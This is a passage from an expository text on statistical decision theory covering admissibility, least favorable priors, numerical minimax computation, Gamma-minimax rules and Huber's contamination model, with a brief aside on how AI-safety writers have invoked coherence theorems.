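Wald's theorems for ordinary priors assume compactness and continuity. Duanmu and Roy point out in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) that these assumptions fail for the normal mean with squared error. To get around such limits, Wald called a rule *Bayes in the wide sense* if, along some sequence of priors, its average risk comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The sample mean qualifies because its excess over the Bayes risk is 1/(1 + τ²), which goes to zero as τ grows. The wide-sense Bayes rules form a complete class under much more general conditions, but the class also includes inadmissible rules. In p dimensions the sample mean's excess is p/(1 + τ²), which still goes to zero, so the sample mean qualifies even when p ≥ 3, where the James–Stein estimator dominates it.

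Another approach takes limits of the estimates themselves. As τ grows, the Bayes estimate τ²X/(1 + τ²) approaches X for each observation. Duanmu and Roy quote a theorem of Brown's under which every admissible rule is such a limit of Bayes rules, for priors on finite sets of states. The theorem requires, among other things, a strictly convex loss that grows without bound as the action goes to infinity. A limit of Bayes rules can still be inadmissible, and the sample mean in three dimensions is again an example.

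Jerome Sacks instead replaced the sequence of priors with one *improper prior*, which has infinite total weight. A flat weighting of the whole line makes m constant, as the formula for the conditional mean required, so the Bayes estimate after observing x is exactly x. The average risk of X under this weighting is infinite, so one has to minimize expected loss separately for each observation. For exponential families (a class that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions) and suitable convex losses, every admissible estimator is Bayes in this generalized sense. Duanmu and Roy regard both this repair and the previous one as departures from Bayesian analysis proper that introduce paradoxes ordinary priors do not produce.

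Two further repairs use the extended priors of the previous section, and the right notion for them is weaker than admissibility. A rule is *extended admissible* if no other rule improves on it by at least some fixed ε > 0 in every state. Heath and Sudderth proved that every Bayes rule for a finitely additive prior is extended admissible. They also proved the converse when the loss is bounded and the available rules form a convex set. Squared error on the whole line is unbounded, so their converse doesn't cover the sample mean.

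Duanmu and Roy remove that restriction by allowing infinitesimals. They prove that, among rules with finite risks, a rule is extended admissible if and only if its average risk under some nonstandard prior is within an infinitesimal of the best. For the sample mean, the prior can be a normal distribution with an infinite standard deviation K, and the excess average risk, p/(1 + K²), is infinitesimal in any number of dimensions. This is consistent with Stein's result because the James–Stein improvement approaches zero for distant means, so it isn't at least some fixed ε > 0 everywhere. Duanmu and Roy also use their theorem to prove that, if the states form a compact set and all risks are continuous, the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for ordinary priors.

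Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, show that if the available rules form a convex set, a rule is admissible if and only if it is exactly Bayes among the ordinary rules for a nonstandard prior that gives every state positive, though possibly infinitesimal, probability. In the coin example, suppose heads has infinitesimal probability q. Forecasting 0 has an average loss of q, while forecasting an ordinary number a > 0 has a larger average loss, q + a(a − 2q). Forecasting 0 is therefore Bayes among ordinary forecasts for a prior that gives both heads and tails positive probability.

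### Acting as if one had a prior

The theorems give a user a reason to replace a dominated rule, since a better rule has no higher risk in any state. They give no reason to prefer one admissible rule to another, and an arbitrary Bayes rule may be a poor replacement. In the urn problem, naming urn 1 after red or green is dominated, but replacing it with the admissible rule of always naming urn 2 raises the risk under urn 1 from 2 to 10.

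The theorems also don't imply that someone who uses an admissible rule holds a prior. Someone who names urn 1 only after seeing a green ball acts like a Bayesian whose prior probability for urn 1 is anywhere from about 15 to 55 percent, but may have taken the rule from a manual and have no opinion about the urns. Schneeweiss stresses that Bayes rules matter in Wald's theory even when the parameter is not random and no prior exists.

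Writers on rational agents have nevertheless used the theorem to defend Bayesian decision theory. Demski prefers it to arguments that an agent with inconsistent beliefs or preferences would accept a losing series of bets or trades. Those arguments depend on hypothetical exploitation, whereas the complete class theorem points to a better policy in the problem the agent actually faces. In the comments, jessicata objected that the theorem shows only how to rationalize a choice after the fact, not how the agent arrived at it. jessicata's example was a bargaining procedure that never maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities but can still reach an outcome that is optimal for some weights. Demski basically agreed.

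Writers on AI safety had cited the complete class theorem, among others, as proof that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that agents must have them. For example, an agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Its preferences are then incomplete, because if it were indifferent between the two, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) similarly objects that the theorem presupposes a utility function.

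A commenter replied to Thornley that every theorem has assumptions and that a summary in English need not list them all. By the end, the two agreed on what the theorems prove and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had misdescribed them. Thornley is right about the mathematics. Wald's framework assigns a numerical loss to every action in every state, and the risk set cannot be constructed without those numbers. Demski sketches a way to derive them from weaker assumptions, without the expected utility axioms of independence and continuity, but the sketch still starts from a preference ordering within each state. The theorem does not require the agent to know in advance how to trade off losses between states, since the prior it supplies provides the weights.

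## Finding least favorable priors in estimation problems, from 1950

The minimax theorems show that least favorable priors exist under certain conditions, but not how to find them. In estimation problems, statisticians first found them by guessing a prior and checking the risk of its Bayes rule. Few problems have a solution simple enough to guess, so researchers now compute approximate solutions for the rest.

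### Guess and check

The check uses a condition from the discussion of minimax theorems. If the largest risk of a Bayes rule for a prior equals the rule's average risk under that prior, then the rule is minimax and the prior is least favorable. This is because their shared value is at most the game's lower value and at least its upper value, and the lower value never exceeds the upper value, so all three must be equal.

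An *equalizer rule* has the same risk in every state. Its average risk under any prior therefore equals its largest risk, so it passes the check if it is Bayes for some prior. Constant risk alone is not enough. When X is normal with mean θ and variance 1, the estimator X + 5 has a squared-error risk of 26 at every θ, while X has a risk of 1. Constant risk is also not necessary, since the risk may be lower in states that have probability zero under the prior.

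The numerical methods depend on an approximate version of this check. Suppose a rule's largest risk exceeds the lowest average risk possible under a given prior by ε. The upper and lower values of the game both lie between these two risks, so the rule is within ε of minimax and the prior is within ε of least favorable, even if the rule is not Bayes for that prior.

### A coin of unknown bias

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann studied the best-known example in a 1950 paper. A coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and the user estimates p from the number of heads X in n tosses, under squared-error loss. The obvious estimate, X/n, has risk p(1 − p)/n, which is largest for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands the same way.

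Since heads and tails play the same role, a symmetric prior is a natural guess. The distribution Beta(a, a) has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵃ⁻¹. Its Bayes estimate is (X + a)/(n + 2a), as if the user had seen 2a extra tosses, half of them heads. This estimate has variance np(1 − p)/(n + 2a)² and bias a(1 − 2p)/(n + 2a). Adding the variance to the squared bias, and replacing (1 − 2p)² with 1 − 4p(1 − p), gives the risk

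[a² + (n − 4a²) p(1 − p)] / (n + 2a)².

The risk does not depend on p when a = √n/2. The estimate is then (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its risk is 1/(4(√n + 1)²). Because this estimate is both an equalizer rule and the Bayes rule for the Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior, it is minimax and that prior is least favorable.

| Tosses | Least favorable prior | Minimax risk | Risk of X/n at p = 0.5 | Risk of X/n at p = 0.1 | Minimax rule has lower risk for p between |
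|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.07 and 0.93 |
| 4 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.0278 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.00207 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 0.0000245 | 0.000025 | 0.000009 | 0.43 and 0.57 |

With few tosses, the minimax rule is attractive because it has lower risk than X/n for most values of p. With 10,000 tosses, its largest risk is only 2 percent lower than that of X/n, and it does worse than X/n unless the coin is nearly fair. At p = 0.1, its risk is almost three times that of X/n.

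The least favorable prior changes with the number of tosses, which is awkward if it is supposed to represent someone's belief about the coin. For four tosses it is uniform. For one toss it favors very biased coins, and for 10,000 it puts most of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. This happens because a large sample overwhelms any fixed prior, so the Bayes estimate approaches X/n, which has its highest risk at p = 1/2. To make the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible, the prior must therefore concentrate near 1/2 as n grows.

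Priors other than the beta can also be least favorable. The Bayes estimates for n tosses depend only on the prior's first n + 1 moments (the averages of p, p² and so on), so any prior that shares these moments with the beta prior has the same Bayes rule and is also least favorable. For one toss, a prior that gives probability 1/2 each to p = 0.146 and p = 0.854 has the same mean and variance as Beta(1/2, 1/2). Both priors give estimates of 1/4 after tails and 3/4 after heads. Using the minimax rule therefore doesn't imply a choice between the two priors.

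The least favorable prior also depends on the loss. Benko, Coroian and colleagues (2016), in *Probability, Minimax Approximation and Nash-Equilibrium. Estimating the Parameter of a Biased Coin*, solve the same problem for absolute error, |p − estimate|. With one toss, the minimax estimates are again 1/4 and 3/4, but the least favorable prior puts probability 1/4 on p = 0, 1/2 on p = 1/2 and 1/4 on p = 1. With two tosses, it puts probability about 0.175 on each of p = 0 and p = 1, and about 0.325 on each of p = 0.361 and p = 0.639.

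Under absolute error, ties between Bayes rules occur again. With the one-toss prior, any estimate from 0 to 1/2 is Bayes after tails, and any from 1/2 to 1 is Bayes after heads. Always answering 1/2 is therefore a Bayes rule. It has the same average loss as the minimax rule, 1/4, but its largest risk is 1/2. Benko and colleagues find the minimax rule another way, and prove that for any number of tosses the risk of an optimal rule reaches its maximum somewhere between each pair of neighboring estimates. For five tosses, they report a largest expected absolute error of 0.131, compared with 0.1545 for the rule that is minimax under squared error.

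### A normal mean without bounds

Guess and check fails when no least favorable prior exists. An example is estimating the mean θ of a normal observation X with variance 1, under squared error, when θ can be any real number. As shown in the discussion of admissibility, the estimator X has risk 1 for every θ and is minimax, but it is not a Bayes rule for any prior.

The proof used a sequence of priors instead of a single prior. Under the prior N(0, k), with mean 0 and variance k, the lowest average risk is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.9 for k = 9 and 0.99 for k = 99. This risk approaches 1 as k grows, but no prior reaches 1, because X would then be a Bayes rule for that prior, which is impossible. Uniform priors on longer and longer intervals would also work.

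The Bayes rule for each prior N(0, k) shrinks X toward zero, and its risk grows without bound as θ moves away from zero. So although a prior with large k is nearly least favorable, its Bayes rule is far from minimax.

### A bounded normal mean

If the user knows that θ lies between −m and m, a least favorable prior exists. Montiel Olea and Zubova cite a proof that it is unique and puts all its weight on finitely many points.

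For small m, a good guess for the least favorable prior is to give probability 1/2 to each endpoint. The Bayes estimate after observing x is then m · tanh(mx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. By symmetry, its risk is the same at both endpoints, so the prior is least favorable if the risk is no higher anywhere between them. When m = 1, the risk is 0.450 at the endpoints and 0.394 at θ = 0. George Casella and William Strawderman proved in 1981 that the two-point prior is least favorable for m up to about 1.05.

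For wider intervals, the guess fails. When m = 1.5, the same kind of rule has a risk of 0.444 at the endpoints and 1.216 at zero, because it pushes most estimates toward 1.5 or −1.5 even when the true mean is 0. Moving some probability to the middle therefore raises the lowest achievable average risk. The least favorable prior gains a third point at zero, and more points as m grows.

The argument that the number of points stays finite also applies to many other problems. A least favorable prior can put weight only where the minimax rule's risk is at its maximum. With normal data, the risk of a bounded estimator is an analytic function of θ, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that reaches its maximum at infinitely many points of a bounded interval must be constant. The minimax rule's risk function can't be constant, because the rule's estimates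 all lie between −m and m, so the same formula gives a risk that grows without limit for θ far outside the interval. The maximum therefore occurs at finitely many points. This argument doesn't apply to the coin problem with squared error, where the minimax rule's risk is constant and the prior can therefore be spread over all values of p.

Peter Bickel described the limit for large m in 1981. Let g be the density of X after averaging over the prior. The Bayes estimate is x + g′(x)/g(x), and its average risk works out to

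1 − ∫ g′(x)²/g(x) dx.

The integral is the Fisher information of g, which is small when g is spread out and changes gently. The least favorable prior minimizes it. When m is large, adding noise of variance 1 hardly alters the prior's shape, so g is close to the prior. Among densities on the interval, cos²(πθ/2m)/m has the least Fisher information, π²/m². Bickel proved that the least favorable priors, rescaled to the interval from −1 to 1, approach the density cos²(πx/2) as m grows, and that the minimax risk is approximately 1 − π²/m². The least favorable prior therefore puts little weight near the endpoints of a very long interval, whereas on a short interval it puts all its weight on them.

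### Climbing toward the prior

Between these extremes, the points and their weights have to be found numerically. The search is easier because the best average risk f(π) is a concave function of the prior. For each fixed rule, average risk is linear in the prior, and the minimum of a collection of linear functions is concave. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so a method that keeps increasing f(π) cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

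The direction of the climb comes from the risk function. Suppose that the priors are on a finite grid of states θ₁, …, θ_I and that d is the Bayes rule for π. Using d against another prior π′ is never better than using the best rule for π′, so

f(π′) ≤ r(π′, d) = f(π) + sum over i of (π′ᵢ − πᵢ) R(θᵢ, d).

The risks R(θᵢ, d) therefore form a *supergradient*, the slopes of a flat surface that touches f at π and lies above it everywhere else. To raise f, one shifts probability toward the states where the current Bayes rule has high risk. The shifts have to be small, because moving all the probability to the worst state would make the problem easy.

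Montiel Olea and Zubova apply a version of this idea, called stochastic mirror ascent, to the bounded normal mean:

1. Place I equally spaced points on the interval from −m to m and give them equal weights.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to obtain a prior, and compute its Bayes estimator, which is the posterior mean.
3. At each grid point, simulate one observation with that point as the true mean, and record the squared error of the estimator.
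4. Multiply the weight of each point by exp(η × its squared error), where η is a small step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for J rounds, and average the priors from all the rounds.

A single simulated error is a very noisy measure of risk, but it is right on average, and the noise largely cancels over many rounds. The final estimator is the Bayes rule for the averaged prior.

The guarantee depends on a tolerance ε that the user picks. With M = 4m², which is the largest possible squared error, the method needs a grid of about (6m³ + 8m²)/ε points, a step size of ε/(2M²) and about 8M² ln(I)/ε² rounds. With probability at least 1 − α, the best average risk under the resulting prior is then within

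ε(1 + √(ln(1/α)/ln I))

of the highest possible. Montiel Olea and Zubova also prove that as ε shrinks, the computed prior converges to the least favorable one and the largest risk of its Bayes rule converges to the minimax value.

The guarantee is loose for the tolerances they use. At m = 1 they set ε = 0.1, which requires 141 grid points and 63,345 rounds. With 95 percent probability, the prior's best average risk is then within 0.18 of the minimax value of 0.45, but the best linear estimator already comes within 0.05 of that value. The approximate check shows that the rule performs far better than the guarantee requires. For each m from 1 to 4, they compare the average risk under the computed prior with an upper bound on the estimator's largest risk. The bound uses simulated risks at 200,000 points and allows for higher risks between those points. The average risk and the upper bound differ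 by considerably less than ε. For m up to 1, where the exact minimax value is available, it always falls between the two.

The best linear estimator's worst-case risk is never more than 25 percent above the minimax value, so no estimator can reduce it by more than 20 percent. The largest reduction found was almost 18 percent, at m = 1.6, and the computation took about 45 seconds on a personal computer. At m = 3, the full computation takes about 2.3 million rounds and two hours. Stopping after 15 minutes lowers the reduction at m = 3 from about 14 percent to almost 6, and with a five-minute limit the computed rule does worse than the linear one for m above roughly 3. The step size and number of rounds are chosen for the largest conceivable errors. Calculations with the errors that actually occurred suggest that between a half and a fifth as many rounds would be enough for m between 1 and 2.

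They use the method to combine two estimates of how an economy responds to a shock, one unbiased but noisy and the other more precise but possibly biased. The scaled difference between the two estimates is a normal observation whose mean is the scaled bias, so limiting the bias turns the problem into estimating a bounded normal mean. They limit the bias by assuming that the simpler model's misspecification explains at most 1 percent of the residual variance. For a sample of size T, the bound m on the mean is then √(0.01T), so the least favorable prior again depends on the amount of data as well as on the user's assumption. In four published macroeconomic studies, m is between 1.52 and 1.64, and the combined estimate ends up close to the unbiased one.

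### Searching over rules

Economists often compute minimax rules by discretizing the states, finding an approximately least favorable prior and reporting its Bayes rule. This method works for estimating a bounded normal mean, where each prior has one Bayes estimator and a small change in the prior changes the estimator's risk only a little. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method can fail in other problems.

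In their example, a policy maker has an estimate of a policy's effect in an experiment and must decide what fraction of a different population to treat. The estimate is normal with variance 1, and the effects in the two populations may differ by up to 3. The loss is *regret*, the shortfall from the best decision given the true effect. The minimax value is 1.5. A mirror ascent over 50,601 possible states produces a prior whose lowest achievable average risk is 1.451, which is within the chosen tolerance of 0.15 from the minimax value. But the Bayes rule for that prior, which treats everyone if the estimate is positive and no one otherwise, has a largest risk of 1.744.

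The failure occurs because the exact least favorable prior makes the effect in the experiment certain to be zero, and the effect in the new population equally likely to be 3 or −3. The experiment then provides no information about the effect that matters, so every rule is Bayes, and a small error in the prior can lead the algorithm to any of them. The remedy is to choose at random among the Bayes rules that the algorithm computed in all the rounds. This randomized rule is guaranteed to be within ε of minimax, even though the Bayes rule for the final prior is not.

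Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also search from the user's side. They start with equal weights on a finite menu of I rules, all with risks between 0 and M. In each round they find the state where the current mixture has its highest risk, then multiply each rule's weight by exp(−η × its risk in that state), where η = ε/M². The answer is the average mixture over T = 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds, rounded up. This procedure is known in computer science as the Hedge algorithm.

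Its guarantee rests on a bound on how much the changing mixture can lose by comparison with any fixed rule. Over the T rounds, its average risk in the states that nature chose is at most ε above that of the best single rule on the menu. Since each of those states was the worst for the mixture at the time, the largest risk of the average mixture is no higher than this average. And the best single rule's average risk is simply the best average risk under the prior that gives each of nature's T choices equal weight. Therefore

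largest risk of the average mixture ≤ best average risk under nature's choices + ε.

This is the approximate check again, so the same run produces both a nearly minimax rule and a nearly least favorable prior. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the argument also proves that the two values of the game are equal for any finite set of rules with bounded risks. A user can compute both sides of the inequality after each round and stop once they are close enough.

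In the policy example, the algorithm ran for 9,974 rounds in about four minutes on a menu of 501 rules, each of which treats everyone if the estimate exceeds a given threshold. The resulting mixture has a largest risk of 1.5002. The fraction of the population it treats rises gradually with the estimate, whereas the Bayes rule for the approximate prior switches from treating no one to treating everyone when the estimate crosses zero. The method requires a reliable way to find the worst state for any mixture, which can be a hard optimization problem. If the menu is only part of a larger set of rules, the comparison must use the best average risk over the whole set.

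Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, apply an older method, fictitious play, to the problem of choosing between treatments. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly makes the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to a solution of any finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The number of treatment rules grows enormously with the sample size, but finding the best reply to a prior doesn't require comparing them all, because Bayes' theorem gives the best treatment for each possible sample separately. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, they restrict nature's choices to a grid and use a variant of Robinson's method. They note that fictitious play performs poorly in some games. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues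 compared it with their own algorithm in two examples, and both methods did well.

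## Worst cases over a limited set of priors, from 1951

With 10,000 tosses, the least favorable prior for a coin's bias concentrates near 1/2, even if the user knows that the coin came from a maker of heavily biased coins. A user with some knowledge of this kind, but not enough to settle on one prior, can collect all the priors that agree with it and guard against the worst of them. If Γ is this set, a *Gamma-minimax rule* minimizes

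max over π in Γ of r(π, δ).

The Gamma-minimax rule is the Bayes rule when Γ contains a single prior and the minimax rule when Γ contains every prior, so Vidakovic's *Γ-Minimax* (2000) places the criterion between the two. Users can define Γ by fixing moments or probabilities, or by including every prior within some distance (such as a Wasserstein distance) of a central one. Average risk is linear in the prior, so if Γ is convex and the other conditions of a minimax theorem hold, a Gamma-minimax rule is a Bayes rule for a least favorable member of Γ.

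Herbert Robbins proposed the criterion in a 1951 paper about making many decisions of the same kind at once. In his main example, each number on a long list is either 1 or −1, and the user must guess each one from an observation with normal noise of variance 1. The minimax rule guesses 1 if the observation is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it is wrong 15.9 percent of the time, whatever the numbers are. Its least favorable prior makes 1 and −1 equally likely. But if 90 percent of the numbers are 1, a user who knew this could lower the error rate to 7.0 percent. On a long list, a rule that first estimates the proportion from the average of the observations does almost as well.

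I. J. Good, a Bayesian, came to a similar criterion in 1952 because he thought people's beliefs are usually too vague for exact probabilities. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) cites his later argument that people find it easier to state a class of priors than a single one.

### When the user knows only the mean and variance

Suppose X is normal with mean θ and variance 1, the loss is squared error, and the user knows only that the prior for θ has mean μ and variance τ². Consider the linear estimator

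d(X) = μ + w(X − μ), with w = τ²/(τ² + 1).

The risk of d at θ is w² + (1 − w)²(θ − μ)². Averaging over any prior in Γ replaces (θ − μ)² with τ², so the average risk is w² + (1 − w)²τ², which simplifies to τ²/(τ² + 1). No prior in Γ therefore gives d a higher average risk than any other. The normal prior with mean μ and variance τ² belongs to Γ, and d is its Bayes rule, so no other rule has a lower average risk under that prior. Therefore d and this normal prior form a saddle point.

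For μ = 10 and τ² = 4, the linear estimator moves an observation of 15 to 14, and its average risk is 0.8. Another prior in the set puts probability 1/2 on each of 8 and 12. The best rule for that prior has an average risk of 0.27, but its average risk would be 1.70 if the prior were normal. The linear estimator has an average risk of 0.8 under both priors.

The prior's normal shape follows from the normal noise and squared error, which make its Bayes rule linear; the user did not have to assume it. The answer is the same if the user knows only that the variance is at most τ², because the average risk of d rises with the variance. However, the guarantee covers the risk averaged over the prior, not the risk in every state. In the example, the risk at θ is 0.64 + 0.04(θ − 10)², which exceeds the risk of X itself when θ is more than 3 away from 10.

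### A favored prior with a cap on the largest risk

Some users have a particular prior in mind but don't want to rely on it entirely. For them, Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed minimizing average risk under a guessed prior π₀, but only among rules whose largest risk is at most a chosen amount above the minimax risk.

This turns out to be a Gamma-minimax problem. Take a number ε between 0 and 1, and look for the rule that minimizes

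(1 − ε) r(π₀, δ) + ε max over θ of R(θ, δ).

The largest risk equals the largest average risk over all priors π, so this sum is the same as

max over π of r((1 − ε)π₀ + επ, δ).

The rule therefore guards against every prior that gives weight 1 − ε to π₀ and weight ε to an arbitrary prior. Let C be the largest risk of the minimizing rule, and suppose ε is below 1. No rule whose largest risk is at most C can have a lower average risk under π₀, because its sum would then be lower too, so the minimizing rule solves the capped problem with cap C. Conversely, if randomized rules are allowed, the achievable pairs of average risk and largest risk have a convex lower boundary, and its slope at any cap above the minimax risk gives a matching ε.

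In the urn problem from the section on complete classes, suppose that experience suggests a probability of 0.8 for urn 1:

| Cap on the largest risk | When the user names urn 1 | Average risk under the guess | Matching ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 1.20 | 0 to 2/17 |
| 3.6 | After green or blue | 1.52 | 2/17 to 7/22 |
| 3 | After green, and after blue with probability 3/4 | 1.80 | 7/22 |
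| 24/11 (about 2.18) | After green, and after blue with probability 9/22 | 2.18 | 7/22 to 1 |

Raising the cap from 2.18 to 3.6 cuts the average risk by almost a third if the guess is right. At ε = 7/22, the least favorable mixture gives urn 1 a probability of 6/11. Every cap from 2.18 to 3.6 leads to a Bayes rule for that mixture, so the choice of cap determines which of these rules is used.

### Computing the rule with a neural network

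Statisticians have found explicit Gamma-minimax rules for only a few kinds of problem. Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, train a neural network to act as the estimator. The network takes a data set as input and returns an estimate. Γ contains all priors that satisfy a finite list of conditions on averages, such as a range for the prior mean or a minimum probability for some interval. Training alternates between two steps on a finite grid of possible data distributions:

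1. A linear program finds the prior on the grid that satisfies the conditions and gives the current network its highest average risk.
2. A gradient step changes the network's weights to lower its average risk under that prior.

The method then adds new distributions to the grid and repeats the training. It finds them with a random search that favors distributions that fit the prior information reasonably well and give the current network high risk. Qiu and Luedtke also feed an existing estimator directly into the network's final layer and start training from that estimator, so the network only has to learn a correction.

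They test the method on a problem with a known solution. The user has ten draws from an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and wants to estimate its mean p, knowing only that the prior average of p is 0.3. The solution resembles the minimax rule for a coin. It adds √10 imaginary draws with an average of 0.3, which gives 0.072 + 0.760 times the sample mean. If every draw is either 0 or 1, the risk is (0.4p + 0.09)/(√10 + 1)². This is linear in p, so its average depends only on the prior mean and equals 0.0121. Other distributions with the same p have a smaller variance and so a lower risk. The estimator is also the Bayes rule for a beta prior with mean 0.3, so the estimator and this prior form a saddle point. The minimax rule with no prior information has a risk of 0.0144 for every coin.

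The network that started from the sample mean ended at 0.071 + 0.767 times the sample mean. Another network, started from random weights, took 6,000 training steps on the first grid instead of 2,000 and reached the same average risk to three decimal places.

A harder test uses a population with 188 categories. From a sample of 100 individuals, the user predicts how many new categories another 200 would reveal, which is 48 on average. Under the strongest prior information, the prior mean of this average is between 45 and 50, and the average has at least a 95 percent probability of being between 40 and 55. The weakest information widens these ranges to 35 to 60 and 20 to 75. The network's mean squared error is 22 with the strongest information, 56 with an intermediate version and 76 with the weakest, compared with 146 for the better of two existing estimators. All three versions are centered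 close to the truth, however, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a user would lose if the information were wrong. In a similar test on estimating entropy, the network's error is 0.033 with strong information and 0.046 with almost none, compared with 0.041 for an existing estimator.

Because the risk is not convex in the network's weights, the theory guarantees only that training gets close to a local minimum. Qiu and Luedtke also warn that their stopping test can pass even when the rule is far from Gamma-minimax, for example if the latest grid added too few distributions. The prior that the linear program returns may not be least favorable.

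### Nature's move before or after the data

The Gamma-minimax rules described so far are complete plans, chosen before the data arrive. A user could instead wait for the data, update every prior in Γ, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the resulting posteriors. Statisticians call this the *conditional* version of the criterion. Both approaches lead to the same actions when there is a single prior, but can lead to different ones when there is a set of priors.

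Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, give an example in which a user sees X and then predicts Y, each of which is 0 or 1. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1. The user knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3 but knows nothing about how X and Y are related. The best plan is to predict 1 whatever X is, for an expected loss of 1/3. But once the user sees X, the conditional probability of Y = 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so under the conditional criterion the user should toss a fair coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. Since this is true for both values of X, a user who follows the criterion knows beforehand that they will abandon the plan after seeing X.

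Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict with two games against a bookie. In the first, the bookie picks the joint distribution before anyone sees X. If the bookie makes Y = 1 unlikely when X = 0, he must make Y = 1 more likely than 2/3 when X = 1, so that its overall probability stays at 2/3. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing X and can make Y = 1 unlikely whichever value came up. Both games have equilibria. The plan is optimal in the first game, and the coin toss is optimal in the second. Seeing X can hurt the user in the second game because the bookie sees it too.

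They also prove that some rule is optimal in both games if the set allows any of its distributions of Y given X = 0 to be combined with any of its distributions of Y given X = 1 and any of its probabilities for X. And if, for every possible distribution of Y, the set includes a case where X and Y are independent, then some optimal plan ignores X, because nature can always make X uninformative about Y.

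The two versions can disagree even when the user knows exactly how the data depend on the state. In the urn problem, let Γ contain every prior that gives urn 1 a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. This range includes 6/11, so the best plan is still the minimax rule, which names urn 1 after a blue ball with probability 9/22. The conditional rule does so with probability 5/8. Someone using the conditional rule in effect faces a prior of 0.5 after a green ball and 0.6 after a red one, although the urn was chosen before either ball was drawn. The largest average risk over Γ is 2.23 for the conditional rule and 2.18 for the best plan.

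In the Monty Hall problem, the disagreement comes only from a tie. A car is equally likely to be behind each of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, whose habits are unknown, opens another door with a goat behind it. Always switching loses 1/3 of the time, whatever the host's habits. Grünwald and Halpern say that conditioning leads instead to a coin toss between the two closed doors, which loses half the time. But after the host opens a door, the car could be behind door 1 with any probability from 0 to 1/2, so switching and tossing a coin have the same worst-case loss, 1/2, and the conditional criterion allows either.

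If one fixed but unknown distribution produces both the data and the outcome, the planning version gives the correct guarantee for a rule's average performance. The conditional version is more cautious than that guarantee requires, but it limits the expected loss given the data the user has seen.

### Parameters that no amount of data can settle

Economists use sets of priors for a different reason. In many of their models, even unlimited data would only narrow a parameter to a range, so the choice of prior over that range matters however large the sample is.

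In one example, Giacomini and colleagues use growth rates of wages and employment to estimate how strongly labor supply responds to wages. If both growth rates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, this elasticity can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. They use one prior for the quantities that the data can reveal. For the elasticity given those quantities, they take a benchmark prior and allow every prior that departs from it by no more than a chosen amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then minimize the worst posterior expected loss, as in the conditional version. All the priors in the set predict the data equally well, so the data can't be used to rule any of them out.

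The worst prior within this distance multiplies the benchmark density by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. For squared error, it shifts weight toward values far from the estimate. If the variances and covariance are known, the estimate stays near the benchmark's mean when the allowed distance is small. When the distance is very large, the estimate moves to the middle of the range, 1.25, provided the benchmark covers the whole range. Giacomini and colleagues suggest choosing the distance by asking what range of prior means the researcher finds reasonable.

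Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, drop the benchmark. They take the worst case over whatever the data cannot determine and average over the remaining uncertainty. They trace this approach to a principle that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. In one application, they consider whether to offer job training to young people in Germany, given 14 randomized trials in other populations. They assume that the effect in Germany differs from each trial's effect by at most C times a measure of how different the two populations are. Each trial then gives a lower and an upper limit on the effect in Germany, and the tightest limits form the range of possible effects.

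If the range of possible effects runs from −1 to 3, not treating could forgo a gain of 3, while treating could do harm of 1, so the rule is to treat. Christensen and colleagues average this comparison over the uncertainty in the estimates instead of simply plugging in the estimated effects, and for some groups this reverses the recommendation. The two methods can differ because the range depends on the largest of several uncertain limits. For example, if two independent lower limits both have estimates of 0 and standard errors of 1, the larger of the true limits is 0.56 on average under a flat prior.

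The recommendation also depends on C, which the trials cannot determine. An earlier analysis set C to 0.025, but no value of the effect then satisfied all the estimated limits, so Christensen and colleagues raised C to 0.25.

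## Huber's least favorable distributions for contaminated data, from 1964

The problems so far assumed that the user knows how the data depend on the true state, though not the state itself. Peter Huber relaxed this assumption in 1964 by studying measurements of an unknown number θ when the measurement errors are only approximately normal. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits him with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of the "approximate validity of a parametric model".

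In Huber's *contamination model*, the errors have the distribution

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε is a known share such as 5 percent, and H is any distribution symmetric around zero. H might describe faulty instruments or typing mistakes. Hodges and Lehmann's set of priors has the same form, but here nature chooses the distribution of the errors, and θ has no prior at all.

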